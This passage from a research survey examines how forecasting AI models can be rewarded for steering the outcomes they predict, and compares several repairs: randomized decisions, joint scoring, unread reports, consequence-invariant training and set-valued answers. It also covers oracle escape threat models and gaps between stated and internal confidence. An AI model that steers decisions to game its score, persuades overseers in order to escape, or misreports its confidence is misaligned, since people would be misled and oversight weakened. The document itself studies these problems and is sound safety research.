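A reporter may even lie about the likely outcome of the action that the decision maker takes. Suppose a bank approves a loan only if the reported chance of default is below 20%, and otherwise sends the applicant to a scheme in which half the borrowers default. The true chance of default on the loan is 25%. An honest report sends the applicant to the scheme, where the best possible expected Brier score is −0.25. A report of 19% gets the loan approved and has an expected score of −0.19. Boeken and colleagues prove that,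 for nearly every ordinary score, some way of responding to forecasts creates an incentive like this, even when the target is forecast-invariant.

### Randomizing, or paying for results

The decision maker can remove the incentive by giving every action some chance of being chosen. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, divide the reporter's score by the probability dₐ with which the decision maker was going to take the chosen action a. The reporter then expects

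Σ dₐ · (1/dₐ) · (expected score for a) = Σ (expected score for a).

The probabilities of choosing each plan cancel, so the reporter gains nothing by changing them. In the example with the Brier score, an honest reporter expects a total score of −0.25 − 0.1875 = −0.4375 whether plan A has a 99% or a 1% chance of being chosen. Reporting 0.2 for plan A lowers the expected score by 0.09.

Chen and colleagues designed the method for decision markets, in which traders update a forecast for each action and earn the improvement in its score. Traders in these markets can also profit from misleading the decision maker. Suppose a manager must hire one of two developers, and the market gives them a 60% and an 80% chance of finishing on time. A trader who believes the true figures are 70% and 80% can earn money only if the manager hires the weaker developer, because only that forecast needs correcting.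 Under ordinary scoring, the trader therefore gains by reporting a very low chance for the stronger developer. Reweighting removes this incentive too, at least for a trader who reports once.

Chen and colleagues prove that strict honesty about every action is impossible unless every action has a positive chance of being chosen, including actions that the decision maker knows to be bad. The method multiplies the score for an action with a 1% chance by 100, and the largest possible payment grows without limit as the chance approaches zero. Hudson adds that people often cannot commit to taking a terrible action at random and may not know the exact probabilities with which they decide. Training a model this way would also take about a hundred decisions for each scored example of an action with a 1% chance.

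Rewarding the reporter for good results avoids randomization. Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed in 2020 that the reporter should receive a share of the decision maker's utility, a number that measures how good the result is. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, and the reporter believes that plan A has a 0.5 chance of success and plan B a 0.25 chance, both parties want plan A. But the reporter's expected reward is the same whether it states 0.9 or 0.5 for plan A, since the decision maker chooses plan A either way.

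Boeken and colleagues solve this problem when the designer knows that the expected utilities of any two actions differ by more than Δ. They add a strictly proper score for the chosen action, scaled to lie between 0 and Δ so that it is too small to make a worse action attractive. With Δ = 0.2 and the score 0.2 × [1 − (r − y)²], an honest reporter expects a total reward of 0.65. Exaggerating plan A's chance to 0.9 lowers this to about 0.62, and steering toward plan B lowers it to about 0.41.

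The reporter is now honest about the chosen plan but has a stake in the outcome, which a neutral forecaster was supposed to lack. Hudson objects that people find it very hard to write down their utility in full. The payment can also fail if the outcome changes what the decision maker wants or prevents an honest account of the result. A capable reporter could then earn more by influencing that account than by recommending the best action.

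### Scoring reporters against each other

In Hudson's joint scoring rule, two or more reporters each give a forecast for every action, and the decision maker takes the action with the most attractive forecast from any reporter. Each reporter earns its own proper score for that action minus the average of the others' scores, as in the contests of Kilgour and Gerchak. The rule doesn't require a utility function or bad actions taken at random.

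Suppose two reporters both know that the true chances are 0.5 for plan A and 0.25 for plan B. If both are honest, the decision maker chooses plan A and each earns zero. If only one states 0.2 for plan A, the other's report of 0.5 still gets plan A chosen, and the dishonest reporter loses 0.09 under the Brier score. If both state 0.2, the decision maker chooses plan B, but either reporter could earn 0.09 by telling the truth about plan A. Similarly, if both overstate plan B's chance as 0.9, either can earn 0.42 by switching to the true 0.25, because the rival's report still gets plan B chosen.

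With two reporters, a short argument shows that steering cannot increase a reporter's reward in any equilibrium, a state in which neither reporter gains by changing its reports alone. Either reporter can guarantee itself a reward of zero by copying the other, so neither gets less than zero in equilibrium. Their rewards add up to zero, so neither gets more. Making an event easier to predict raises both scores equally, and subtracting one score from the other cancels the gain. Hudson proves that with two or more reporters, the decision maker takes the best action in every equilibrium and every reporter is honest about that action.

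Reports on the other actions can still be somewhat wrong, since nobody scores them. Large errors are risky, because a rival could profit by getting the misreported action chosen. If the decision maker randomizes suitably among the actions worth considering, honest reports on all of them become strictly best. Unlike Chen and colleagues' method, this never requires giving catastrophic actions a chance of being chosen. For a long list of actions, the decision maker can repeatedly ask which half contains the better action, which takes about ten comparisons for a thousand actions.

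Hudson also proves that a scoring rule must be zero-sum in this way if it treats all actions, outcomes and reporters alike and guarantees both the best action and honest reports about it. Hudson concludes that such honesty is very unlikely to arise by accident, so a designer would have to build the competition in deliberately.

These theorems assume that all reporters know the true probabilities. If one reporter knows something the others don't, it may again have an incentive to steer. Suppose two reporters both know that plan A has a 0.5 chance of success. Plan B's true chance is 0.45, but only one of them knows this, and the other believes and reports 0.1. The better-informed reporter earns nothing if the decision maker chooses plan A. If it reports 0.51 for plan B, the decision maker chooses plan B and the reporter expects to earn 0.35² − 0.06², or about 0.12. Much like the trader in the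 decision market, it steers the decision toward the worse plan to profit from what only it knows.

Another of Hudson's decision rules always chooses an action on which the reporters disagree, if there is one, which makes honesty strictly best for every action. This rule depends even more on shared knowledge. If the reports contain even small errors, the reporters disagree about every action, and the choice no longer depends on what the decision maker wants.

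Hudson tested joint scoring in a simulated world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight numbers describing the situation. A neural network with random parameters supplied the true probabilities. The simulated decision maker usually took the actions with the best forecasts. Training used the log score and let the gradient pass through each forecast's effect on the decision, so that an ordinary model would learn to steer outcomes.

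Hudson compared the ordinary model with two zero-sum versions. In one, the model competed against an identical copy of itself, and in the other, against a second forecast from the same network with different parts randomly switched off. The ordinary model became the most accurate on the actions that the decision maker took, because it steered the decision maker toward predictable ones. Its accuracy over all actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the decision maker's utility stopped improving. With both zero-sum versions, accuracy over all actions and the decision maker's utility kept improving.

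A second experiment started from a model that already steered. Competing against an identical copy had nearly the same effect as blocking the gradient through the decision. Competing against a slightly different forecast removed the steering faster and more completely. Hudson suggests this may be because the decision maker tried more of the actions.

These results support the theory, but they don't show that competition is necessary in gradient training, since a developer can also block the gradient. Competition matters more when steering can arise in other ways, such as when a model searches for high-scoring reports or a developer keeps the highest-scoring model. The experiments tested neither case. The forecasts that did differ came from one network with the same inputs, so they are also weak evidence about reporters with very different knowledge.

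### Paying for accuracy without predictability

Changing what the score measures can also remove the incentive for a single reporter. If p is the event's probability after the report r, the expected Brier score is −p(1 − p) − (r − p)². Steering can increase this score by raising the first term, −p(1 − p). A reward of −(r − p)² alone would depend only on the report's accuracy.

Chan proposes a simple version that keeps the audits and fines described earlier but replaces the score with a fixed salary. The reporter then maximizes its pay by minimizing the expected fine. Chan acknowledges that it is unclear how to impose such a fine on an algorithm.

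Boeken and colleagues estimate the squared gap from outcomes instead. They need at least two independent outcomes that occur under the same forecast and the same action, for instance when a hospital applies one forecast to many similar patients. If n outcomes have an average of p̂, the estimated penalty is

(p̂ − r)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1).

Subtracting the second term corrects for the chance variation in p̂, so the estimate is right on average for any n ≥ 2. With two outcomes y₁ and y₂, the formula simplifies to (y₁ − r)(y₂ − r). Each factor averages p − r, and the outcomes are independent, so the product averages (p − r)².

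In the earlier example with a fixed point of 0.6 and an influence of 0.5, the ordinary Brier score favored a report of 1, which raised the event's probability to 0.8. The new penalty averages 0.04 for that report and zero for a report of 0.6. Boeken and colleagues prove a similar result for conditional forecasts: forecasts that are correct for every action that might follow them receive the smallest penalty. The target does not have to be forecast-invariant, as long as a correct forecast exists.

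The method needs a second outcome, so it can't score a one-off event such as an election. It also assumes that the reporter knows what each report would lead to. Suppose a reporter thinks that one action's chance of success is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7, and is certain that another's is 0.5. Its best possible report on the first action has an expected penalty of 0.04, compared with zero for the second. Although the reporter no longer gains by making outcomes predictable, it still gains by steering people toward actions whose odds it already knows.

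### Scoring only reports that nobody reads

Another approach is to score a report only when nobody has acted on it. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) designed such a system for an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. They assume the worst case, that the oracle could persuade its readers to release it if it had a reason to.

After the oracle answers, a random draw decides whether its answer will be scored or read. With a small probability, the program hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and automatically gives the oracle a proper score. Otherwise, it gives the oracle a reward of zero and shuts it down before people read the answer. A scored answer cannot influence the event, so the oracle does best by reporting the probability that the event would have if nobody read the answer. The oracle must not be able to tell beforehand whether people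 will read its answer, because if it knew they would, it would have no reason to be accurate.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on 26 fictional companies with a small neural network that learned only from hidden predictions. When people see a prediction, a company's profit is 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted profit. For example, a company that would otherwise have earned 6 earns 7.8 if people see a prediction of 6. Only a prediction of 10.5 would have come true for that company once published. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones.

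Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that such an answer describes the wrong world, because people who have read it know that its premise is false. The objection matters to an investor who wants to know next year's profit, but it matters less for a warning. A city that asks about floods wants to know what will happen if it does nothing, so that it can prevent the harm. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) likewise says that, for future risks, people want predictions that turn out false because somebody acted on them.

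A program must also be able to settle the questions without human readers. To ask whether a treatment works, a hospital would have to test the treatment even when the program hides the answer. When the first answer stays hidden, no one can put the same question to another oracle, because an oracle that expected this would predict a world in which people read the second answer.

Learning is slow if only hidden answers are scored. With a 1% chance of hiding an answer, the oracle gets about one scored example per hundred questions. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* hides answers only in the world model that the oracle uses for planning, so no real answers need to be hidden. The accuracy of the answers then depends on how well that model predicts what would happen if nobody read them.

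Training on events that are already over, as AlphaBet did, also prevents a report from changing the outcome, but it does not show whether the model will try to steer outcomes once people read its forecasts. Armstrong and O'Rourke's design removes the incentive in that case too, because even an oracle that cares only about its score gains nothing from a published answer. This holds only if the oracle cannot tamper with the automatic scoring.

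### Training that ignores consequences

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, want to prevent a model from caring about its score in the first place. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, contains a predictor that estimates the probability of statements about the world. Separate code, which they call the scaffold, decides which predictions to release. They set several conditions for training the predictor:

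- The data stay fixed during a training run. Later effects of its predictions may enter only the dataset of a future run, as ordinary observations.
- The loss is zero for exactly one predictor, the one whose probabilities all follow from the prior assumptions and the data by Bayes' rule.
- Neither the loss, nor the update rule, nor the choice among saved versions may favor a predictor because of what its published answers would cause, whether the effects are real, predicted or merely desired.
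- The predictor must treat its published answers as actions from outside and learn to predict their effects, but no training signal may flow back through those answers.

Under these conditions, the predictor may forecast the effects of its own answers but may not be rewarded for those effects. This rules out using a live Brier score as the reward, or keeping the model with the best live record.

Bengio and colleagues also give a formal condition, consequence-invariance. It considers every relabeling σ of possible worlds that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. One example is swapping heads and tails for a fair coin that someone will toss next year. If σQ is the predictor Q with its questions relabeled, the loss J and the training process ν must satisfy

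J(σQ) = J(Q) and ν(σQₜ | σQₜ₋₁) = ν(Qₜ | Qₜ₋₁).

Here ν(Qₜ | Qₜ₋₁) is the chance that a training step leads from predictor Qₜ₋₁ to predictor Qₜ. A training process that favored a predictor for making heads more likely would treat it differently from its mirror image, so it would violate the condition.

In one example from Bengio and colleagues, a position on the number line moves one step left or right at a time, and the published forecast can shift the probability of a step to the right between 1/4 and 3/4. A predictor that pushed the position toward 5 from both sides would break the mirror symmetry between left and right. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this symmetry allows steering toward zero. It would also allow steering away from zero on both sides, which would make every step easier to predict. Other symmetries might exclude this, but the direct ban on rewarding consequences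 protects against it more clearly. How the ban relates to the formal condition is still an open question.

The main safety theorem concerns predictors that are dangerous even when the scaffold blocks answers that the predictor itself estimates to be harmful. At every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C · R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss before training starts, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and C to be modest because nothing in training favors those errors.

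To illustrate, Bengio and colleagues describe a mental-health chatbot that can do severe harm only if the predictor wrongly approves 100 messages to each of 100 users. If each error had a 1% chance and all were independent, the probability would be 10 to the power −20,000. But errors in a neural network share causes, and one wrong generalization about what harms people could produce all 10,000 at once. The theorem still holds because it does not assume independence, but without independence the example gives little indication of how small R is. Bengio and colleagues say that neither R nor C can be computed directly in practice. They suggest searching for dangerous predictors among models with similar losses, which could show that R is too large but not that it is small.

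Scientist AI is only a set of requirements so far. The predictor would need data that separate established facts from statements people have made, and Bengio and colleagues do not specify how to produce such data. It also could not start from a pretrained language model, which rules out the forecasting models trained so far. The theorem does not cover misuse, honest mistakes or several predictors that interact.

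### Reporting a range instead of choosing

Even a predictor with no stake in the outcome may find that several different reports would each be accurate if published. Scientist AI leaves the choice to the scaffold, which looks for a report q such that, if q is published, the predictor's estimate of the event's probability is also q. If there are several, the scaffold follows written and audited criteria, such as choosing the one with the lowest predicted harm. If there are none, it can choose the report with the smallest mismatch. In the bank-run example, it could publish 10% rather than 90%. This choice still affects whether the bank fails, but people can inspect the criteria behind it.

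Heitzig wants to remove the choice altogether. Suppose a founder asks how likely a startup is to succeed, and investors will read the answer. Reports of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each come true, so an oracle that must give one number would be deciding the company's future. Heitzig's oracle reports a set of probabilities instead. Let f(C) be the probability of success after readers see the set C. Readers may narrow the set down and act on any part of it, so Heitzig requires

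C = {f(C′) : C′ is any part of C}.

Each value in the set is then one that some reading of the answer would bring about, and no reading can make the answer false. "Any part" includes the empty set, which stands for giving no answer. Usually many sets meet the requirement, but by the Knaster-Tarski theorem one of them lies inside all the others, and the oracle reports that one. If the report doesn't affect the event, the set contains only the ordinary probability.

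For yes-or-no questions, Heitzig simplifies the answer to an interval. One end is the startup's chance of success if no answer is published, say 0.4. Publishing 0.4 would lower that chance to about 0.31, publishing 0.31 would lower it to about 0.23, and so on toward 0.1, so the reported interval runs from 0.1 to 0.4. This result assumes that a higher published number never lowers the chance of success, and that readers react to a range no more extremely than to the numbers in it.

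The rule leaves the oracle no discretion, but the starting point can determine the answer. If the startup's chance with no answer were 0.79, the interval would run from 0.1 to 0.79, but at 0.81 it would run from 0.81 to 0.9. Heitzig also offers a version that includes every self-fulfilling number. In a variant of the example where uncertainty unsettles the founder, this version's interval runs from 0.1 to 0.9, which gives investors very little information.

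To compute the set, a model has to predict how readers would react to many answers that nobody will publish. Heitzig proposes to train that model with an ordinary proper score and to leave the search for the set to separate code, so that no gradient runs through the choice of answer. But only the reaction to the published set can be observed, and Heitzig lists how to estimate the other reactions as an open question.

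### Which repair to use, and how to test them

| Repair | What it needs | What it makes honest | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions, reweighted scores | a known, positive chance for every action | forecasts for all actions | occasional bad actions, huge payments |
| Utility plus a small proper score | a measurable utility, a known gap between actions | the forecast for the chosen action | a stake in the outcome |
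| Score differences | reporters with the same knowledge | the forecast for the chosen action | steering returns with private knowledge |
| Estimated squared gap | several outcomes for each forecast | forecasts for actions that may follow | useless for one-off events |
| Unread reports | scoring that is safe from tampering | the forecast if nobody reads it | few scored reports |
| Consequence-invariant training | fixed data, few dangerous predictors | no exact guarantee in finite training | no reward for live accuracy |
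| Set-valued answers | predictions of how readers react | a range that stays true when read | wide answers, or ones that depend on the baseline |

Randomizing is the most dependable choice for frequent, low-stakes decisions because its guarantee holds regardless of what the reporter knows. For rare decisions with serious consequences, nobody would accept random actions, and there are no repeated outcomes to average. The remaining options rest on assumptions that are harder to check, such as that reporters have equal knowledge or that training never produces a model with its own goals.

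A field experiment could test several of the repairs on charity appeals. Most people do not donate, so a worse appeal has a more predictable result, and the ordinary Brier score rewards a model for steering the charity toward it. If one message brings donations from 10% of recipients and another from 2%, an honest forecast has an expected score of −0.09 for the better message and about −0.02 for the worse one. Language models would forecast the donation rate for each of several messages, and the charity would send most recipients the message with the highest forecast. It would send each of the other messages to a random share of recipients, to measure the donation rates even of messages that received low forecasts.

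Copies of one model would each train on the ordinary Brier score, reweighted scores, score differences, the estimated squared gap, or only on unread forecasts. To test the assumption of shared knowledge, some competing copies would have the same donation records and others different ones. Some models would know the payment rule and have time to compare possible reports before answering. In another condition, researchers would repeatedly keep the models with the highest live scores, even though each model had trained only on past appeals.

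A model that steers would give forecasts that are too low for the better messages, but only when the charity acts on the forecasts. If models trained on the ordinary score steered and those trained on score differences did not, even with different records, Hudson's rule would work in cases its proof does not cover. If steering appeared only in models that compared reports or survived selection, blocking the gradient would not be enough to prevent it. If no model steered despite having enough data to discover the reward, the incentive would matter less for current training methods than the theory suggests.

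## Do calibrated reports express what the model believes?

Suppose that training goes well. The model gives its best answers, has no rivals, cannot affect the outcomes, and states probabilities that match the observed frequencies. Those probabilities could still differ from the ones it acts on, because a stated 70% has three possible targets:

- the frequency of the event among similar cases, such as the share of right answers among those to which the model gives 70%;
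- the best probability given the model's evidence, which for AlphaBet is the one that the retrieved articles support;
- the internal estimate, if there is one, that guides the model's other behavior, such as abstaining or accepting a bet.

A proper reward depends only on reports and outcomes, so it directly tests whether reported probabilities match outcome frequencies. Researchers have to infer from other behavior whether a report matches the model's internal estimate.

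Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones right, and sees equal numbers of each. Its internal activity differs between the two groups, and when it is allowed to abstain, it answers the easy questions and declines the hard ones. Yet it reports 60% confidence in every answer. Its ECE is zero, but its average Brier score is −0.24, whereas reports of 0.9 and 0.3 would average −0.15. A strictly proper reward therefore pushes the model to report different probabilities for the two groups, which it already distinguishes when deciding whether to abstain.

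The same reward can also pull reports away from beliefs. Suppose the model bets on easy questions as if it were 99% sure, but gets only 90% of them right. A human forecaster who was 99% sure would report 99%, because people calculate their expected score from their own beliefs. A policy gradient averages scores over real outcomes, so it moves the model's report toward 90%, whether or not its bets also change.

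Real models can report nearly the same probability for every question. Lee and Lee trained Qwen2.5-7B with RLCR on HotpotQA, and it answered 54.7% of similar test questions correctly with an ECE of 0.07. But its Brier score was −0.25, about what it would get by always reporting 55%. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on a task about authors' ages, and DeepSeek V4's reported probabilities averaged 88% with a standard deviation of only 5.2 percentage points.

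### Whether reports guide choices

Interpretationism is the philosophical view that a system has certain beliefs if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and holds them. Smolin and Wilder (2026) turned this into a test in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. The models they tested judged 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments.

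Each case came with 16 prompts. Some asked for a probability and others for a decision, given a threshold, the costs of errors or betting odds. Smolin and Wilder estimated one hidden number per case from some of the responses and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, it ranked pairs of held-out responses correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions. Stated probabilities were fairly good measurements of the hidden number, especially in capable models.

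*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for treating a stated probability as a belief. The model's actions should give an observer who already knows that probability no further information about the outcome, and they should shift systematically as the probability rises. The model that always states 60% fails the first condition because its abstentions reveal which questions are hard. Real models also failed it in diagnosis tasks from four medical settings, but the actions of the strongest ones added little information beyond their reports.

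Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, studied abstention on 1,000 multiple-choice questions. Before giving each model the option to abstain, they recorded the probability it assigned to its chosen answer and the confidence it stated. The two measures had a correlation of only 0.3 to 0.4, but in all four models each helped to predict abstention even when the other was known. Stated confidence was therefore related to the decision to abstain but did not fully account for what guided it.

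They also added a pattern of activity to Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, while it was answering. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when they pushed it toward low confidence and on 7.0% when they pushed it toward high confidence. This is weaker evidence about belief than it seems, because the pattern may partly encode the choice to abstain. They had found it by comparing questions on which the best answer was much more probable than abstaining with questions on which the margin was small.

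These experiments tested general-purpose models. They show that stated probabilities can be connected to choices, but they don't show that training with a proper score creates or preserves the connection.

### Whether a learned mapping is enough

A skeptic can reply that the reward teaches the model to associate surface features of a question, such as its topic or an obscure name, with particular probabilities. An outside observer could learn the same associations. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) describes a predictor that judges whether a named model will answer a question correctly, and one version does this without seeing the answer.

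Relying on such features does not rule out belief, since doctors also estimate risks from a patient's age and symptoms. The skeptic's case depends on whether the estimate affects only the stated number or also the model's other choices.

Transfer to new tasks provides mixed evidence. In Lee and Lee's experiments, RLCR training on mathematics greatly reduced ECE on unseen tasks but barely improved how well the reports separated right answers from wrong ones. AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.65 to 0.66 for Qwen3-8B. These models probably learned mainly to state lower confidence, which they could do without assessing individual questions. Damani and colleagues found better transfer after training on HotpotQA, with AUROC on unseen tasks rising from 0.54 to 0.68.

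In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) traced the source of the stated confidence, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. A confidence signal formed just after the answer, before the model had processed the request for a rating. When they replaced the activity at that position with activity from a low-confidence question, the stated confidence fell, although the text had not changed. Token probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activity at this position explained 38%. The model therefore does not work out the number from scratch when asked, but a learned mapping could also produce such a signal.

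### Agreement, token probabilities and probes

Researchers often compare stated confidence with the agreement among repeated samples. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) finds agreement a poor substitute, because separate samples often repeat the same error. Agreement also depends on how randomly the model samples. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, varied this randomness for Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to forecast events. Agreement fell from 66% to 30%, while accuracy stayed near 37% and stated confidence near 50%. This suggests that agreement is a poor measure of belief, since changing how randomly a model samples should not halve its belief in its answers.

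Token probabilities can rank answers well and still be far too high. On HotpotQA, the RLVR model's probabilities for the words of its answers had an AUROC of 0.72 and an ECE of 0.36. The RLCR model's stated confidence ranked answers nearly as well and was far better calibrated. Damani and colleagues explain that a model usually reaches an answer while reasoning, so it then gives the words of that answer probabilities close to 1 in the answer field.

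Probes often find information that reports leave out. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models with 3 to 9 billion parameters that state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, while probes reach AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8 on the same questions. Sarfati and colleagues compared probes against stated confidence on forecasting questions.

| Model | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe | ECE, stated | ECE, probe |
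|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.10 |

The forecaster's reports already separated right answers from wrong ones as well as the probe did, so its main fault was the scale of its reported probabilities. For GLM-4.5-Air, AlphaBet's starting model, the probe separated them better than the model's reports did, even after Sarfati and colleagues removed cases in which the model's reasoning had already revealed a probability.

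Training for calibration did not close every gap between a probe's estimates and the model's stated confidence. Sarfati and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with a method that adjusts the reasoning and the stated confidence separately. On harder competition problems, a probe had an AUROC of 0.93, and the next best measure, based on token probabilities, had 0.87. Stated confidence still had the lower ECE after recalibration, 0.125 against 0.143.

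A better probe does not show that the model believes the probe's number. Yamin and colleagues point out that a probe learns from correct labels, which add outside information. It may also pick up signals that the model never uses. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that stated confidence and actual accuracy lie along perpendicular directions in the activity of Qwen2.5-7B. This result comes from the base model, whose reports were poorly calibrated, so it does not show whether training with a proper score would align the two directions.

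### Coherence across rival answers

When only one answer to a question can be right, a model's confidence in the different answers should sum to no more than 100%. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question, averaged the confidence given to each distinct answer, and summed the averages. For example, if a model answers "Lyon" twice, with 60% and 70% confidence, and "Paris" once, with 30%, the sum is 65% + 30% = 95%.

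On HotpotQA, the confidences that the RLCR model stated for rival answers to the same question had sums clustered around 1. This is evidence against base-rate reporting, because a model that always stated 62% would reach 1.24 with two rival answers and 1.86 with three. On unfamiliar tasks the sums rose above 1 but stayed closer to 1 than RLVR's. Repeated analyses of the same answer usually led to similar confidences.

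Models without this training can be much less coherent. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) presented each option of a multiple-choice question either as the user's answer or as the model's own. The model gave some wrong answers almost no confidence when they were presented as the user's, but up to 60% when they were presented as its own. Its stated confidence therefore depended on more than how likely the answer was to be right.

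A model can also give several answers at once, each with a probability. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to give three in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average squared gap between each answer's stated probability and its correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so the model earns the most reward on average by stating each answer's chance of being right.

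On medical cases with several acceptable diagnoses, the new model's sets of three answers contained 0.77 correct diagnoses on average. Three separate samples from a model trained with ordinary RLCR contained 0.65 on average and used more than twice as much text. But the new model's first answer was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for a single answer from the RLCR model.

When only one answer can be right, Puri and colleagues directly reward probabilities that sum to at most 1, so such sums are weaker evidence here that the model believes what it reports. In a sample medical output, where several diagnoses could be correct, the model gives tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%. The probabilities didn't have to total 100%, so the model may simply have made them do so out of habit.

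### Rewarding a match with internal confidence

Developers can also directly reward the match between stated and internal confidence. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) call this match faithful calibration in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*. They had models state a confidence for each sentence and rewarded numbers close to the agreement among sampled responses, which served as the measure of internal confidence. They also rewarded correct answers, confidence that matched accuracy, and proper formatting.

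Their method, reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback (RLMF), also asks the model to predict what share of its stated confidences will be close to that agreement. If the prediction is F and the actual share is A, then

Z = 1 − (F − A)².

When an output matches agreement better than the group average, training multiplies that part of its advantage by 1 + Z, where Z is higher when the model judged the match more accurately. But the factor changes little with accuracy. A prediction of 0.9 when the actual share is 0.5 gives 1.84, compared with 2 for a perfect prediction. Some of the benefit may therefore come from giving well-matched outputs more weight.

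Liu and colleagues trained models on 2,000 trivia questions and tested them on ten question sets. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen3-8B scored 0.54 before training, 0.51 after the same training without metacognitive feedback, and 0.83 with it. For Llama-3.1-8B the scores were 0.60, 0.77 and 0.84, so the feedback added much less. The trained models were at least as accurate as the originals.

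These scores show that stated confidence can come to track agreement among a model's sampled answers on unfamiliar questions, but this agreement can differ from the model's belief. Suppose a model gives three possible answers chances of 40%, 30% and 30%. RLCR's reward favors giving the likeliest answer every time and stating 40%. The sampled answers would then all agree, so a reward for matching agreement would favor stating 100%. Liu and colleagues reward matching both agreement and accuracy because they acknowledge a trade-off between the two.

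### A result that would separate belief from a learned mapping

The most informative experiment would change a model's internal confidence and test whether its bets change along with its reports. Researchers would train a model with RLCR without rewarding it for betting or abstaining. In separate conversations about the same answers, they would ask for a probability, offer bets at different odds, and allow the model to withdraw the answer. They would then repeat all three tests while replacing the model's internal activity just after the answer with activity from a low-confidence question, as in the experiments on Gemma.

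If the replacement lowers the stated confidence from 90% to 50%, a model that acts on the estimate it reports should start refusing bets that are worthwhile only above 70%, and should withdraw more answers. If only the stated number changed, that would be evidence for the learned mapping. Running the experiment before and after training would show whether the reward created, strengthened or broke the connection between the model's reports and its actions.

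The researchers would also apply Yamin and colleagues' first condition to the unaltered model. If its bets helped predict which answers were right even when its stated confidence was already known, its reports would omit information it acts on, however well calibrated they were.
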